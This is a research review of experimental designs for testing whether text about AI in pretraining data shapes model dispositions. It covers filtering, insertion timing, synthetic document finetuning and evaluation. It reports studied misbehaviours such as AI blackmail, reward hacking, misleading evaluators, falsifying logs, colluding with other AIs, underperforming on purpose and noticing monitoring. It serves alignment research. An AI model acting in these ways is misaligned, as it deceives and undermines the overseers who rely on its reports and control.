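The flagged text included an article about a public meeting on the ethics of military AI and the opening of an essay on six types of AI that ethical developers should avoid. Text like this may teach a model how an AI ought to behave, so removing it could make the model worse. The measured effect of filtering therefore combines the effects of removing unfavourable portrayals and removing everything else about AI, which may work in opposite directions.

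One sign of this confound would be a filtered model doing badly on plain factual questions about AI. Researchers could rule it out by removing only the unfavourable portrayals and keeping the neutral and favourable text. If the misaligned rate fell as far as it did with the full filter, the portrayals would be enough to explain the drop. But stance is harder to classify than topic. A research paper may describe a deceptive AI in detail to help prevent one, and it isn't obvious whether a model would learn more from the description or the purpose.

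### Ignorance

A model may also choose the good option because it doesn't understand the alternative. If its training data contained little about AIs, it may not have learned what an AI would gain by avoiding shutdown or preserving its goals. Tice and colleagues describe the filtered model as likely ignorant of the considerations behind deceptive behaviour.

Guessing can't explain the result, because guessing would push the score towards 50%, and filtering moved it further away. On personality tests, though, the filtered model scored closer to chance than the unfiltered one. It also scored higher on a group of traits comprising Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave. If filtering had simply given the model a better character, those scores should have fallen too.

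A less obvious gap in a model's knowledge could still lower the misaligned rate. In the question about designing a successor, the misaligned option involves misleading evaluators. A model that has learned only that misleading people is wrong will reject that option, but it might be less likely to do so if it had also learned what an AI could gain from a loyal successor. The better score might then last only until later training or a prompt supplied that information.

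Researchers can test understanding separately, for instance by asking which option would leave the AI in control of its successor. If the filtered and unfiltered models answer such questions equally well, ignorance is an unlikely explanation. The two models averaged 48% and 49% on seven general benchmarks after post-training, but those benchmarks can't replace this test because they mostly cover things like school science and arithmetic. Researchers could also replace the AI in the scenarios with a human employee. If the filtered model chose better there as well, the filter must have changed something broader than the model's expectations about AI.

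Even the frequency of words can affect a test score. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured how well a training corpus matches the vocabulary of a test:

mismatch = − Σ Q(w) log P(w)

Here Q(w) is the word w's share of the words in the test, P(w) is its share of the training text, and the sum runs over all the words in the test. The researchers then selected documents from a web corpus to reduce the mismatch with seven tests, and trained every model on 70 billion tokens, with three seeds for each selection. Accuracy on those tests rose by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit reduction in the mismatch, while average accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend. Selecting documents by their words also selects them by subject, so vocabulary may not be the whole cause.

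Removing text about AI makes the words used in AI scenarios rarer in the training data, which could shift scores in a similar way. The risk is probably smaller for Tice and colleagues' test, where the model answers with the letter of an option, than for tests that compare the probabilities the model assigns to the wording of each answer. Rewriting the options in everyday language would show whether the vocabulary affects the scores.

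Filtering training data can also improve a model's multiple-choice score without clearly improving its behaviour. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed suspicious examples from UltraChat, a collection of chat conversations used for fine-tuning. The resulting models usually chose fewer misaligned multiple-choice answers, but in an automated audit of open-ended conversations they did little better than models fine-tuned on all the data.

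### Over-removal and leakage

Text about AI tends to occur alongside text about other subjects, so filtering it out can also remove some of that other text. For example, if the military writing that Tice and colleagues filtered out makes a model more inclined to seek control, removing it could lower the misaligned rate even if portrayals of AI had no influence.

Glarou and Jaggi measured this kind of damage with a filter for medical text. They deliberately excluded non-medical biology from the category to be removed. Yet in their largest model, with about a billion parameters, filtering raised the loss on biology questions by 0.44, about a third of the 1.27 increase on medical questions. The increase on general questions was 0.03. (The loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer.)

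To test this explanation, researchers could run a placebo filter, which removes the same amount of text from the same subjects and genres, but only from documents that don't mention AI. If the placebo lowers the misaligned rate as much as the real filter does, the portrayals of AI are not responsible.

A more cautious filter would lose less of the neighbouring text, but it would also leak, leaving more of the target text in the corpus. Glarou and Jaggi set their filter to remove the 20% of the corpus that looked most medical. This caught 99% of the medical documents, but with a precision of only 0.45, so more than half of the removed documents weren't medical. They also report a balanced threshold, which maximizes F1, a combined measure of precision and recall:

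F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

At that threshold, recall was 0.85, so 15% of the medical documents would have stayed in the corpus. The reported F1 of 0.78 implies a precision of about 0.72. A third, cautious threshold, used to choose documents for another part of the method, had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.51.

Here is what these rates would mean for an invented corpus of a million documents, 90,000 of them medical:

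| | Strict | Balanced | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical documents removed | 89,100 | 76,500 | 45,900 |
| Medical documents left in | 900 | 13,500 | 44,100 |
| Other documents removed | 108,900 | about 30,000 | about 3,000 |

Moving from the balanced to the strict threshold cuts the leak by a factor of 15. It also removes another 12,600 medical documents and about 79,000 others, roughly six unrelated documents for each medical one. The smaller leak may well justify losing the unrelated documents, because Glarou and Jaggi cite earlier work showing that a model quickly gets better at a filtered subject once even a small number of documents pass the filter.

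Leaked text tends to hide a real effect, since the filtered model still learns from it, while over-removal can produce an effect unrelated to the target. No single threshold prevents both errors, but training models at two thresholds can help to tell them apart. In the invented corpus, the strict filter removes only 16% more medical text than the balanced one but nearly four times as much other text. If most of the change in the trait already appears at the balanced threshold, the loss of other text is unlikely to be the main cause. If the change appears only at the strict threshold, either error could explain it, and researchers would have to restore the unrelated documents to find out which.

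A model can sometimes learn a trait from text that contains no recognizable example of it. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports an experiment on fine-tuning with model-written records of an AI agent at work, some of them generated with prompts that asked for harmful actions. Removing the harmful actions from the records did not eliminate the resulting misalignment. The researchers think the generation prompt left traces throughout the data, perhaps in the agent's choice of tools or the order in which it used them, but they didn't establish how. Ordinary web text doesn't come from a single prompt, so this problem may be specific to synthetic data. But that distinction will become harder to rely on as pretraining corpora include more text written by AI models.

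### Repetition, order and chance

Tice and colleagues filled the gap left by their filter with repeated documents, which gives those documents extra weight and can encourage memorization. Removing an equal amount of random text and filling that gap in the same way controls for this.

In the notation used earlier, with S as the trait score, C as the full corpus and K as the text about AI, let R be an equal amount of random text from outside K, and let F be a set of repeats drawn from what remains when both are gone. The comparison is then

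E[S(C − R + F)] − E[S(C − K + F)]

Both models train on the repeats, so the effect of repetition cancels out, and their text differs only in that one has K where the other has R. Choosing R from the same subjects and genres as K makes this the placebo filter. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes a similar control for fine-tuning data, which compares removing the most influential examples with removing random ones.

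The runs may also differ in ways unrelated to the text. Removing documents usually reshuffles the rest, and training order can affect the result. Tice and colleagues suspect that reshuffling caused some of the fluctuation in their models' benchmark scores. They also pretrained their filtered model themselves but started their unfiltered baseline from a checkpoint that O'Brien and colleagues had pretrained for an earlier project.

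That baseline had the strongest tendency of all their base models to choose answers by position, such as picking the first option, regardless of content. A model that always did this would score exactly 50% when averaged over both orders of the answers, so the habit makes the baseline look somewhat more misaligned than its other choices would. The effect is probably small. If a model picked the first option 60% of the time, near the edge of the usual range, correcting for the habit would lower a score of 45% by about one point and a score of 40% by two or three, far less than the effect of filtering.

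Researchers can largely avoid the problem of order by leaving every retained document in its original place and putting the replacements into the gaps. To account for the remaining variation, they need to train with several seeds, or at least estimate how much two equivalent runs can differ. Kim and colleagues trained small models on five random samples from each of three web corpora and found that accuracy differed little within a corpus, but they measured knowledge and reasoning, and dispositions may vary more.

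Chen, Lee and colleagues allowed for such variation by counting a trait as having emerged only if it rose significantly and by more than the drift they observed after fine-tuning the same model on harmless data, such as questions about astronomy or music theory. The equivalent in a removal experiment would be to train several unfiltered models with different seeds and data orders, and to disregard any effect of filtering that is no larger than the differences between them.

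### Rewriting text and restoring knowledge

Deleting a document removes its facts along with its stance, whereas rewriting it can keep the facts. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 and had a language model rewrite those that scored 1 to 3, adding context and explaining the risks. In one case, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The researchers turned documents scoring 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned those dialogues into moral lessons.

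They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures, gave them all safety training, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. Finally, they measured how often the models complied with harmful requests:

| Pretraining text | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Safest documents only | 43.8% |
| Safest documents and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
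| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons added | 20.0% |

Compared with models trained on raw text, models complied with harmful requests more often when the harmful text was deleted and less often when part of it was rewritten. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. This seems plausible, but limiting a corpus to the safest documents also reduces its variety and factual coverage, which could partly explain the higher compliance.

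Rewriting also changes more than stance. The new versions add explanation as well as disapproval, and their style differs from the originals because a language model wrote them. To isolate stance, researchers would need a sham rewrite, in which the same model rewords the same documents but keeps their original attitude. That would also control for any habits the rewriting model passes on through its text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses the same kind of rewriting and also frames the material as risky, so its results wouldn't separate the effect of neutral knowledge from that of disapproval.

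An experiment on AI portrayals could restore the knowledge without the stance. Researchers would start with the filtered corpus and add plain, factual documents about how developers train, test, monitor and shut down AI systems, without describing any AI as good or bad. Together with the other controls, this would distinguish the main explanations for a fall in the misaligned rate:

| Training text | If unfavourable portrayals raise the rate | If knowledge of AI raises it | If removing any text lowers it |
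|---|---|---|---|
| All text about AI removed | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Equal amount of random text removed | Little change | Little change | Falls |
| Only unfavourable portrayals removed | Falls | Little change | Falls somewhat |
| All text about AI removed, neutral facts added | Falls | Returns | Falls |

The predictions assume that only one explanation is true. If several contribute, as they may, the sizes of the changes would matter more than their directions. Tice and colleagues' run with filtered text and alignment documents doesn't provide the result for the last row, because those documents restored knowledge about AI together with a strongly favourable stance.

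### When bad text makes a model easier to correct

The harm from deleting text may show up only after post-training. In the toxicity experiment from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, the researchers kept the amount of clean web text constant and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of abuse, until it made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They trained two models with a billion parameters on each mixture. These are the average toxicity scores of the models' responses on one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100:

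| | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.4 | 49.5 | +8 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | −2 |
| After preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | −11 |
| With weak steering of activations | 36.3 | 16.3 | −20 |

The forum text raised toxicity in the base models, but after preference training its effect reversed and was even larger. The same removal experiment could therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on when the researchers tested the model.

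The proposed explanation concerns how a model represents a concept internally. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some of them must share directions. The researchers define the entanglement of concept i as

entanglement = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where vᵢ is the direction, of length one, that stands for concept i. In a toy model, a rarely seen feature became less entangled as its share of the data grew. If toxicity has a direction more or less to itself, training or steering can suppress it without disturbing much else. This would explain why toxicity was easier to detect in the activations of models trained on more toxic text.

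The benefit under steering peaked at about 10% toxic text, and strong steering damaged general language ability more in the model trained with forum text than in the clean model. The comparison is also confounded because 4chan differs from ordinary web pages in tone, slang and format as well as toxicity. Adding the same amount of text from a polite forum would have shown whether any informal conversation has a similar effect. A disposition such as self-preservation also may not work like toxicity, which is easy to recognize in a single sentence.

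### The debate over filtering text about AI

The idea of filtering out text about AI is older than these experiments. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) proposed leaving out machine-learning papers and the main forums for discussing AI alignment, so that a model would not learn about its own workings or about methods for detecting and neutralizing a misaligned AI. The essay concedes that a fair number of documents would slip through. The lack of knowledge intended here is a confound in an experiment on dispositions.

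When the team behind the 2026 filtering experiment posted early results on an online forum, one commenter agreed that filtering would probably make models better behaved at first, but expected other problems later. Most of what a model can learn about whether an AI's action is good or bad comes from the text that such a filter removes. A model that had never read about reward hacking might try it less often during reinforcement learning. But if it found a hack anyway and was rewarded for it, it would have less context for interpreting what it had done, and might generalize to worse behaviour.

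The team replied that they didn't expect to recommend filtering. Their main worry was that filtering would badly damage models' understanding of AI risk. Developers hope to use models for alignment research, and policymakers and the public may ask them about the dangers of superintelligence. A model that knew little about the subject would do both jobs poorly. The team preferred to add text about well-behaved AIs. In the published paper, Tice and colleagues leave room for filtering selected text, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when it is being watched.

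Another commenter argued, much as Raemon did in reply to Turner, that a capable agent has a reason to seek power whatever it has read. The commenter added that training on better stories mainly hides the early warning signs. Experiments on a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't settle this, because the model is too weak to carry out plans to seek power.

The prediction about reward hacking is easier to test, and either result is plausible. Yudelson and Ivanov suggested almost the opposite, that reading about reward hacking may teach a model to associate it with a malicious character. In the nearest existing test, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical, financial and sports advice. All of them became broadly misaligned, and no version of the pretraining text gave consistently better results than the others. This doesn't clearly support either prediction, but the models were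 copying bad advice, not discovering a hack and being rewarded for it. A closer test would use reinforcement learning to train filtered and unfiltered models on the same hackable tasks until both hacked equally often, and then compare how they behave elsewhere.

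## Choosing the training stage for the intervention

Hu and colleagues added their documents about reward hacking at the end of pretraining, Tice and colleagues spread theirs throughout pretraining, and Slocum and colleagues trained finished chat models. The same documents can have different, sometimes opposite, effects at different stages. An experiment is therefore good evidence of where a disposition came from only if it intervenes at the stage where the exposure supposedly happened.

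### What each stage imitates

| Stage | Real exposure it resembles | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| From the first token | Stories and essays about AI scattered through web text | The variety of real text, since synthetic documents are denser and more uniform |
| Midtraining | Recent or high-quality text that a developer gives extra weight late in training | Exposure while the model is still forming its basic concepts |
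| Continued pretraining at the end | A last update of a base model with new text | Sparse exposure, with a great deal of other text afterwards |
| SDF on a finished assistant | Further training of a released assistant, for instance on a company's files | The post-training that normally follows the documents |

Only inserting documents from the start of pretraining resembles the way a model is exposed to old science fiction, and it requires pretraining a new model. Midtraining is a common compromise because researchers can start from an existing base model and still run post-training. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used a typical design in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They mixed synthetic documents one to one with ordinary pretraining text, trained a control model on the same number of tokens of unrelated text, and gave both models the same instruction tuning.

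### Why late documents count for more

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Most developers train language models with AdamW, a procedure that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step and then adds an update based on the current batch of text. Let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, λ the weight decay, which sets the strength of the shrinking, and T the last step. The share of update i in the final weights is then

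c_i = η_i λ × (1 − η_{i+1} λ) × (1 − η_{i+2} λ) × … × (1 − η_T λ)

Each later step multiplies an update's share by a number slightly below 1. In a hypothetical run of 50,000 steps with ηλ fixed at 1/10,000, an update made halfway through counts about 8% as much as the last one, and an update made at the start counts about 0.7% as much.

But developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which makes the first factor small for the last documents. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, tested how the two effects combine. They trained ten copies of a model on 50 billion tokens, placing the same 5 billion tokens of code-heavy text in a different tenth of the run each time. When the learning rate dropped sharply after 70% of training, the code text helped most just before the drop. When the rate fell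 steadily to zero, the best position on their curves was slightly before the end. These tests measured how well the models predicted code, so they apply to dispositions only by analogy. But a team that inserts documents when the learning rate is nearly zero may find no effect for that reason alone. SDF usually avoids this problem by starting with a fresh learning rate.

The concentration of inserted documents also differs between training stages. Tice and colleagues' documents made up about 1% of the text when spread throughout training, but half of it in continued pretraining. Concentrated training leaves stronger traces in a model. Minder and colleagues weakened the traces of finetuning in their models' activations by using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated pretraining text.

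Late training often repeats its material too. A given essay about AI may appear only a few times in a web corpus, whereas Hu and colleagues' models made three passes over documents that already repeated the same few facts. Models can tolerate a lot of repetition. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), they could train on the same target data up to 64 times before overfitting, which is when a model keeps improving on its training text but gets worse on new text. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), the gap between performance on training text and on new text grows as a power law, so repeating a small corpus helps only up to a point.

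Finally, documents added late in training reach a model that already has concepts of AI and of character traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) studied when trait concepts form. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average internal activations when it writes as a character with a trait and when it writes as a character without it. Adding the vector to the activations makes the model express the trait more. The researchers extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 saved checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B.

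Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The vector for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from early checkpoints could steer the finished assistant, but they kept changing as training continued. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions (1 would mean the same direction).

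A few million tokens of late documents may be enough to link AI assistants with a trait the model already represents, whereas early text helps build the representation itself. Dispositions aren't necessarily settled in the first 0.22% of pretraining, though. A model needs some representation of evil to write a convincing villain, but that representation doesn't determine how often its assistant behaves like a villain.

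### The same documents at three stages

Tice and colleagues compared stages directly. Besides the models trained on synthetic documents throughout, they trained models that got them only in midtraining, and others that got them in 1 billion tokens of continued pretraining after midtraining. These are the rates of misaligned choices on the article questions, before and after post-training:

| When the documents came | Synthetic tokens | Alignment documents: base model | After post-training | Misalignment documents: base model | After post-training |
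|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Continued pretraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 73.5% | 45.7% |

In the base models, 500 million tokens at the end of training had more effect than 11 times as many spread throughout training. The misalignment documents raised the rate by 29 points when they came last and by 6 points when they were spread throughout.

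After post-training, the model trained on alignment documents throughout made slightly fewer misaligned choices (13.2%) than the model that received them late (15.2%). This ranking is uncertain because each figure comes from a single training run, and the two models tied at about 9% when the prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. Among models pretrained on filtered text, late insertion did better, at 11.9% against 15.6%. The midtraining-only model did worse than either, which doesn't fit a simple rule that earlier or later is better.

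The effect of the misalignment documents depended on when they were inserted. Compared with no documents, late insertion raised the misalignment rate after post-training by 11 points, while insertion throughout training lowered it by 8. A researcher who tested only late insertion would have concluded that such text makes assistants worse, which was false for the model trained on it throughout.

The models given synthetic documents throughout training and those given them only in midtraining saw the same documents in midtraining, so they differ mainly in the 5 billion tokens added earlier. After post-training, the models with the earlier documents made fewer misaligned choices, by 11 points for alignment documents and 18 for misalignment documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that the early misalignment documents may have worked like the 4chan text in the toxicity experiment, by making bad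 behaviour easier to correct in post-training. Alternatively, any early documents about high-stakes decisions may help later training, whatever the AIs in them choose. The models also came from different pretraining runs, so chance may account for part of the difference. The model trained on misalignment documents throughout became markedly less misaligned during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of those documents in its training text hadn't changed. Tice and colleagues couldn't explain why.

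### When early exposure lasts longer

Studies of capabilities show a similar contrast between immediate and lasting effects. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) gave small models a fixed amount of text about music and varied how it was split between pretraining and a separate later stage. Models that saw more of the text in pretraining were worse at predicting music text at first, but they retained more of what they had learned about music after further training on chemistry.

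Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, ran a comparable experiment on values. They had a language model, guided by a constitution, write first-person reflections on about 10% of the documents in a pretraining corpus, and inserted each reflection into its document. About half of the annotated text was harmful and half harmless. The reflections averaged 53 tokens each and added about 0.55% to the training text.

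One model trained on the reflections from the start of training. Another trained on them only in midtraining, where the original documents appeared again as context that the model didn't have to predict. Both models learned to predict the same tokens, but at different times, and then went through the same fine-tuning.

With 3 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, the model with early reflections chose the risky option in moral dilemmas about 19 percentage points less often than the midtraining-only model, which did no better than a model without any reflections. Midtraining alone worked at least as well as early insertion for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. With 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gap on the dilemmas was about 4 points.

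These results make a failed late insertion weaker evidence that a kind of text doesn't matter. From the midtraining-only model alone, one might have concluded that the reflections have no effect on responses to the dilemmas, and from the smaller models alone, that timing hardly matters. The results also seem to conflict with Tice and colleagues' finding that late alignment documents remained almost as effective as early ones. One possible reason is that Tice and colleagues' documents resembled their test, whereas the reflections never targeted the dilemmas. Late text may be enough to change behaviour in familiar situations, while a broader change in values may need earlier exposure, but the studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

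The advantage on the dilemmas also required fine-tuning answers that expressed the same character as the reflections. Minder and colleagues call this requirement persona binding, meaning that post-training has to attach the assistant to a character the model learned in pretraining. Developers don't write post-training data to match the rogue computers of old science fiction, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary stories about AI have an equally lasting effect.

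The best time to start an intervention can depend on the decoding method. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* tested adding rewritten harmful text and examples of refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion training tokens. Under ordinary sampling, base models were safest when this text started after 20% or 60%. With a decoding method that discards continuations the model predicts to be harmful, starting at 0% worked best. A later start also meant less safety text in total, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of timing.

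### SDF on a finished assistant

An experiment that applies SDF to a finished assistant reverses the normal order, because the documents come after post-training. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, measured what difference this makes. They midtrained a base version of Qwen3-14B on documents about an AI with an unusual concern for animal welfare, mixed with web text, and then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. A control model had only web text in midtraining, followed by the same post-training. The researchers then applied SDF with the animal welfare documents to this control model:

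| | Control | Documents in midtraining | SDF on the finished control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of the trait (0 to 100) | 29 | 46 | 66 |
| School mathematics problems solved | 82% | 92% | 3% |
| Strength of preferences (0 to 100) | 18 | 16 | 11 |

The last row shows how far a model's choices between pairs of options are from chance. SDF on the assistant raised the trait by 37 points and midtraining raised it by 17, although both models believed the inserted claims about equally. A developer's full post-training is much larger than 200,000 examples and might reduce the midtraining effect further.

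SDF on the assistant also made the model confuse real and invented things, as Sutradhar and Roger had found in a small model. Nutter and colleagues call this reality drift. In one test, a version of Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real after SDF, up from 1%. The midtrained model showed almost no drift. This matters for research on dispositions because a model that has become unreliable about what is real, or about its own preferences, may behave badly for reasons unrelated to the claim in the documents.

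To find out where the damage begins, Nutter and colleagues trained on the documents at several checkpoints of OLMo-3 32B and added each resulting change in weights to the finished model. Changes learned after instruction tuning or any later stage weakened the model's preferences and its sense of what was real. A change learned before instruction tuning did very little damage. They propose using such a change as a substitute for midtraining, and call this grafting:

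grafted model = base model + change from documents + change from post-training

The formula assumes that post-training would have changed the weights in the same way if the documents had come first. This assumption failed badly in a test on 120-billion-parameter models. When documents about a constitution were actually included in midtraining, the model blackmailed in 31.5% of runs after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 37% for its control. The grafted model blackmailed in 1.2%. Grafting preserved an effect that real post-training had mostly erased, so it is better suited to studying how documents affect a coherent assistant than to explaining why a real one misbehaves.

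Some researchers treat the effect of late insertion as a cautious estimate of the effect of pretraining. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on a few thousand documents linking AI assistants with compassion, and suggested that their method may give a lower bound on the effect of mixing such text into pretraining. The method's advantage over training on question-and-answer examples disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. The moral dilemma results in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* support the idea of a lower bound, but Tice and colleagues' base model results and the reversal in their post-trained models contradict it. An SDF result shows that a finished model can acquire a trait from concentrated, recent text. This makes a pretraining origin more plausible, but it sets neither a lower nor an upper bound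 on the size of the original effect.

### Why late removal is a weaker test

Documents inserted late in training can still give a model new information, but removing documents at that stage can't undo what it has already learned. If Tice and colleagues had filtered only the midtraining text, their model would still have trained on about 92% of the material their blocklist flagged.

Even if stories about AI are the only source of a trait, removing them from the second half of pretraining would change nothing if the model had already fully acquired the trait. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the stories don't matter. This could realistically happen because persona vectors can form that early, although nobody has shown that dispositions follow the same timetable.

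A positive result is more useful, because if the trait weakens when the stories stop, later stories were helping to maintain or strengthen it. A late removal can also be a fair test of something the model first learns during the edited part of training. Nadkarni and colleagues chose facts that met this condition when they retrained from checkpoints, but to do the same for a disposition, researchers would first have to find out when it appears.

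### Matching the stage to the claim

The intervention should happen at the training stage where the exposure is claimed to have occurred, followed by every later stage that the model went through. Testing the claim that science fiction on the web made assistants inclined to blackmail requires changing the pretraining data from the first token, then running full post-training. A claim about documents that a developer added in midtraining can be tested at that stage. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) on a finished assistant is the right way to test whether new documents could change a model already in use.

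The later stages matter because a small fraction of their data can determine the result. Baines and colleagues midtrained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter for assigning trading ships, then fine-tuned it. When the fine-tuning examples were equally consistent with following the charter and maximizing profit, the model followed the charter in 90% of choices. When 2% of the examples favoured profit over the charter, it did so in 13%.

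A team that can't afford a new pretraining run should mix its documents with ordinary text, continue training a base model on the mixture, and then post-train it. The team can then claim that the text contributes to the trait when added late in training. To claim that the trait depends on that kind of text, it would have to pretrain a model without the text from the start.

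## Measuring whether the disposition changed

After training, researchers must test whether the new model's disposition differs from the control's. They need more than one test, because a model that changes only on questions resembling the inserted documents may have learned little more than their content.

### Testing base models and assistants

A base model only continues text, so the test has to elicit the trait in a continuation. Tice and colleagues began each prompt by telling the model that it was an AI, described the scenario and two possible actions, and ended with "Answer: (". The next token should be a letter, so the researchers can compare the probabilities of A and B. This measures what the model predicts an AI would do. Longer answers require example transcripts or light training in the format, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Either can shift behaviour, so every model in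 the comparison needs the same transcripts or training.

An assistant can answer directly, but its answers depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. These are the rates at which Tice and colleagues' post-trained models chose the misaligned option on the article questions:

| Pretraining text | No system prompt | "You are an AI assistant." |
|---|---|---|
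| Unfiltered | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Filtered | 30.8% | 31.4% |

Filtering lowered the rate by 4 points without a system prompt and by nearly 10 with one. On the textbook questions, it lowered the rate by 5 and 13 points. If text about AI had taught the unfiltered model to expect bad conduct from AIs, reminding it that it is an AI should make it choose worse. But the same reminder had no effect on the model that trained on misalignment documents throughout, which this explanation doesn't predict. Researchers should choose their system prompts before they see any results, because the prompt can more than double the apparent effect.

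### Distance from the inserted text

Tests can be ordered by how far they are from the documents:

| Test | What a changed score could mean |
|---|---|
| The questions that inspired the documents | The model recalls what an AI did in a similar document |
| New questions in the same format | The lesson carries over to new scenarios on a familiar subject |
| Open chat | The documents affect answers that the model composes itself |
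| Tasks with tools | The documents affect what the model does over many steps |

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak, Raymond and colleagues, 2026) tested models at all four distances. The researchers started with a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about AIs that choose well (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of documents about AIs that choose badly, without mixing in any other text. A third copy skipped this stage.

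All three copies then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. Korbak and colleagues left out safety training, which could have strengthened or hidden the documents' effect. The finished models were about equally capable.

As expected, the model trained on alignment documents did best on the multiple-choice questions, the one without documents came next, and the one trained on misalignment documents did worst. All three chose the aligned option much more often than in the original experiment, and the differences between them were smaller. The differences were smaller still on the textbook questions, which are slightly less closely related to the documents.

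This order mostly disappeared in chat. The seven chat tests measured, among other things, compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models, deception in conversations drawn from real ChatGPT traffic, and blackmail. The two models trained on documents scored about the same on five of the tests. The model trained on alignment documents behaved better than the one trained on misalignment documents on the blackmail test, but worse on a benchmark of difficult decisions that affect people's well-being. Both models scored at least as well as the baseline on all seven tests.

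The tasks with tools tested whether a model would secretly break rules, underperform on purpose, or cheat on coding problems it couldn't solve honestly. The model trained on alignment documents did best on tests of falsifying logs and colluding with another AI, but worst on a test that involved verifying a long document. The three models' average results across all these tasks did not differ significantly.

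### Salience or character

In chat, both sets of documents left behaviour the same or better. If they had taught the models what kind of character an AI has, the two sets should have pushed behaviour in opposite directions. Korbak and colleagues suggest that the documents made the whole subject of alignment more salient, whatever the AIs in them chose. A model that already has the relevant concepts might then learn good behaviour more efficiently during reinforcement learning. Scores on every chat test except blackmail did improve during that training.

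The experiment can't establish this explanation because it didn't include a control model trained on unrelated documents. Any extra stage of training on short synthetic texts might have produced the same improvement. Each condition also had only one training run, so the two exceptions in chat, which point in opposite directions, could easily be chance.

The group that had created the documents largely accepted the salience explanation but drew more hopeful conclusions. They pointed out that the effect on nearby questions had survived heavy reinforcement learning, and that the model trained on alignment documents did better on some of the tool-using tasks that their documents had targeted more directly. They had built the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question, and expected better documents to have a larger effect. They also acknowledged that it seems harder for descriptions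 to produce good conduct in tasks with tools.

Training on other documents has changed behaviour in situations unlike the training data. Li and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on 41 million tokens of documents about its principles and fine-tuned it on matching conversations. Across four training seeds, the combination substantially reduced misbehaviour in tool-using scenarios that didn't resemble the training data, and it worked better than fine-tuning alone at every amount of fine-tuning data they tried. This effect came from the documents and conversations together, whereas the later training in Korbak and colleagues' experiment was unrelated to alignment.

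Baines and colleagues measured distance within a single task. Their charter for assigning trading ships had seven clauses, and the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of them. The models could learn the other two only from the midtraining documents. Training on those documents raised compliance with these two clauses from 19% to 53% in their largest model, but only from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. On the five demonstrated clauses, control models trained without the documents complied just as well, so a test limited to those clauses would have shown no effect of the documents.

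The OpenAI result is good evidence that these documents, in this amount, did little to shape a reasoning model's behavior in realistic tasks. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of stories that appear throughout pretraining, because the documents came late and made up a small part of the model's training text.

### The chance level

A model with no preference between two options picks the misaligned one half the time, provided that researchers test both orders equally often. The 45% rate of Tice and colleagues' unfiltered base model is therefore weak evidence of a slight preference for the aligned option. Adding misalignment documents throughout training raised the rate to 51%, almost exactly what a model with no preference would score. Only the base models that received those documents late clearly preferred the misaligned option, choosing it 67% and 74% of the time. After post-training,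 even their rates fell to about 45%.

A lower rate can also come from less guessing. Suppose that a model guesses on a share g of the questions and chooses the misaligned option at a rate r on the rest. Then

observed rate = g/2 + (1 − g) × r

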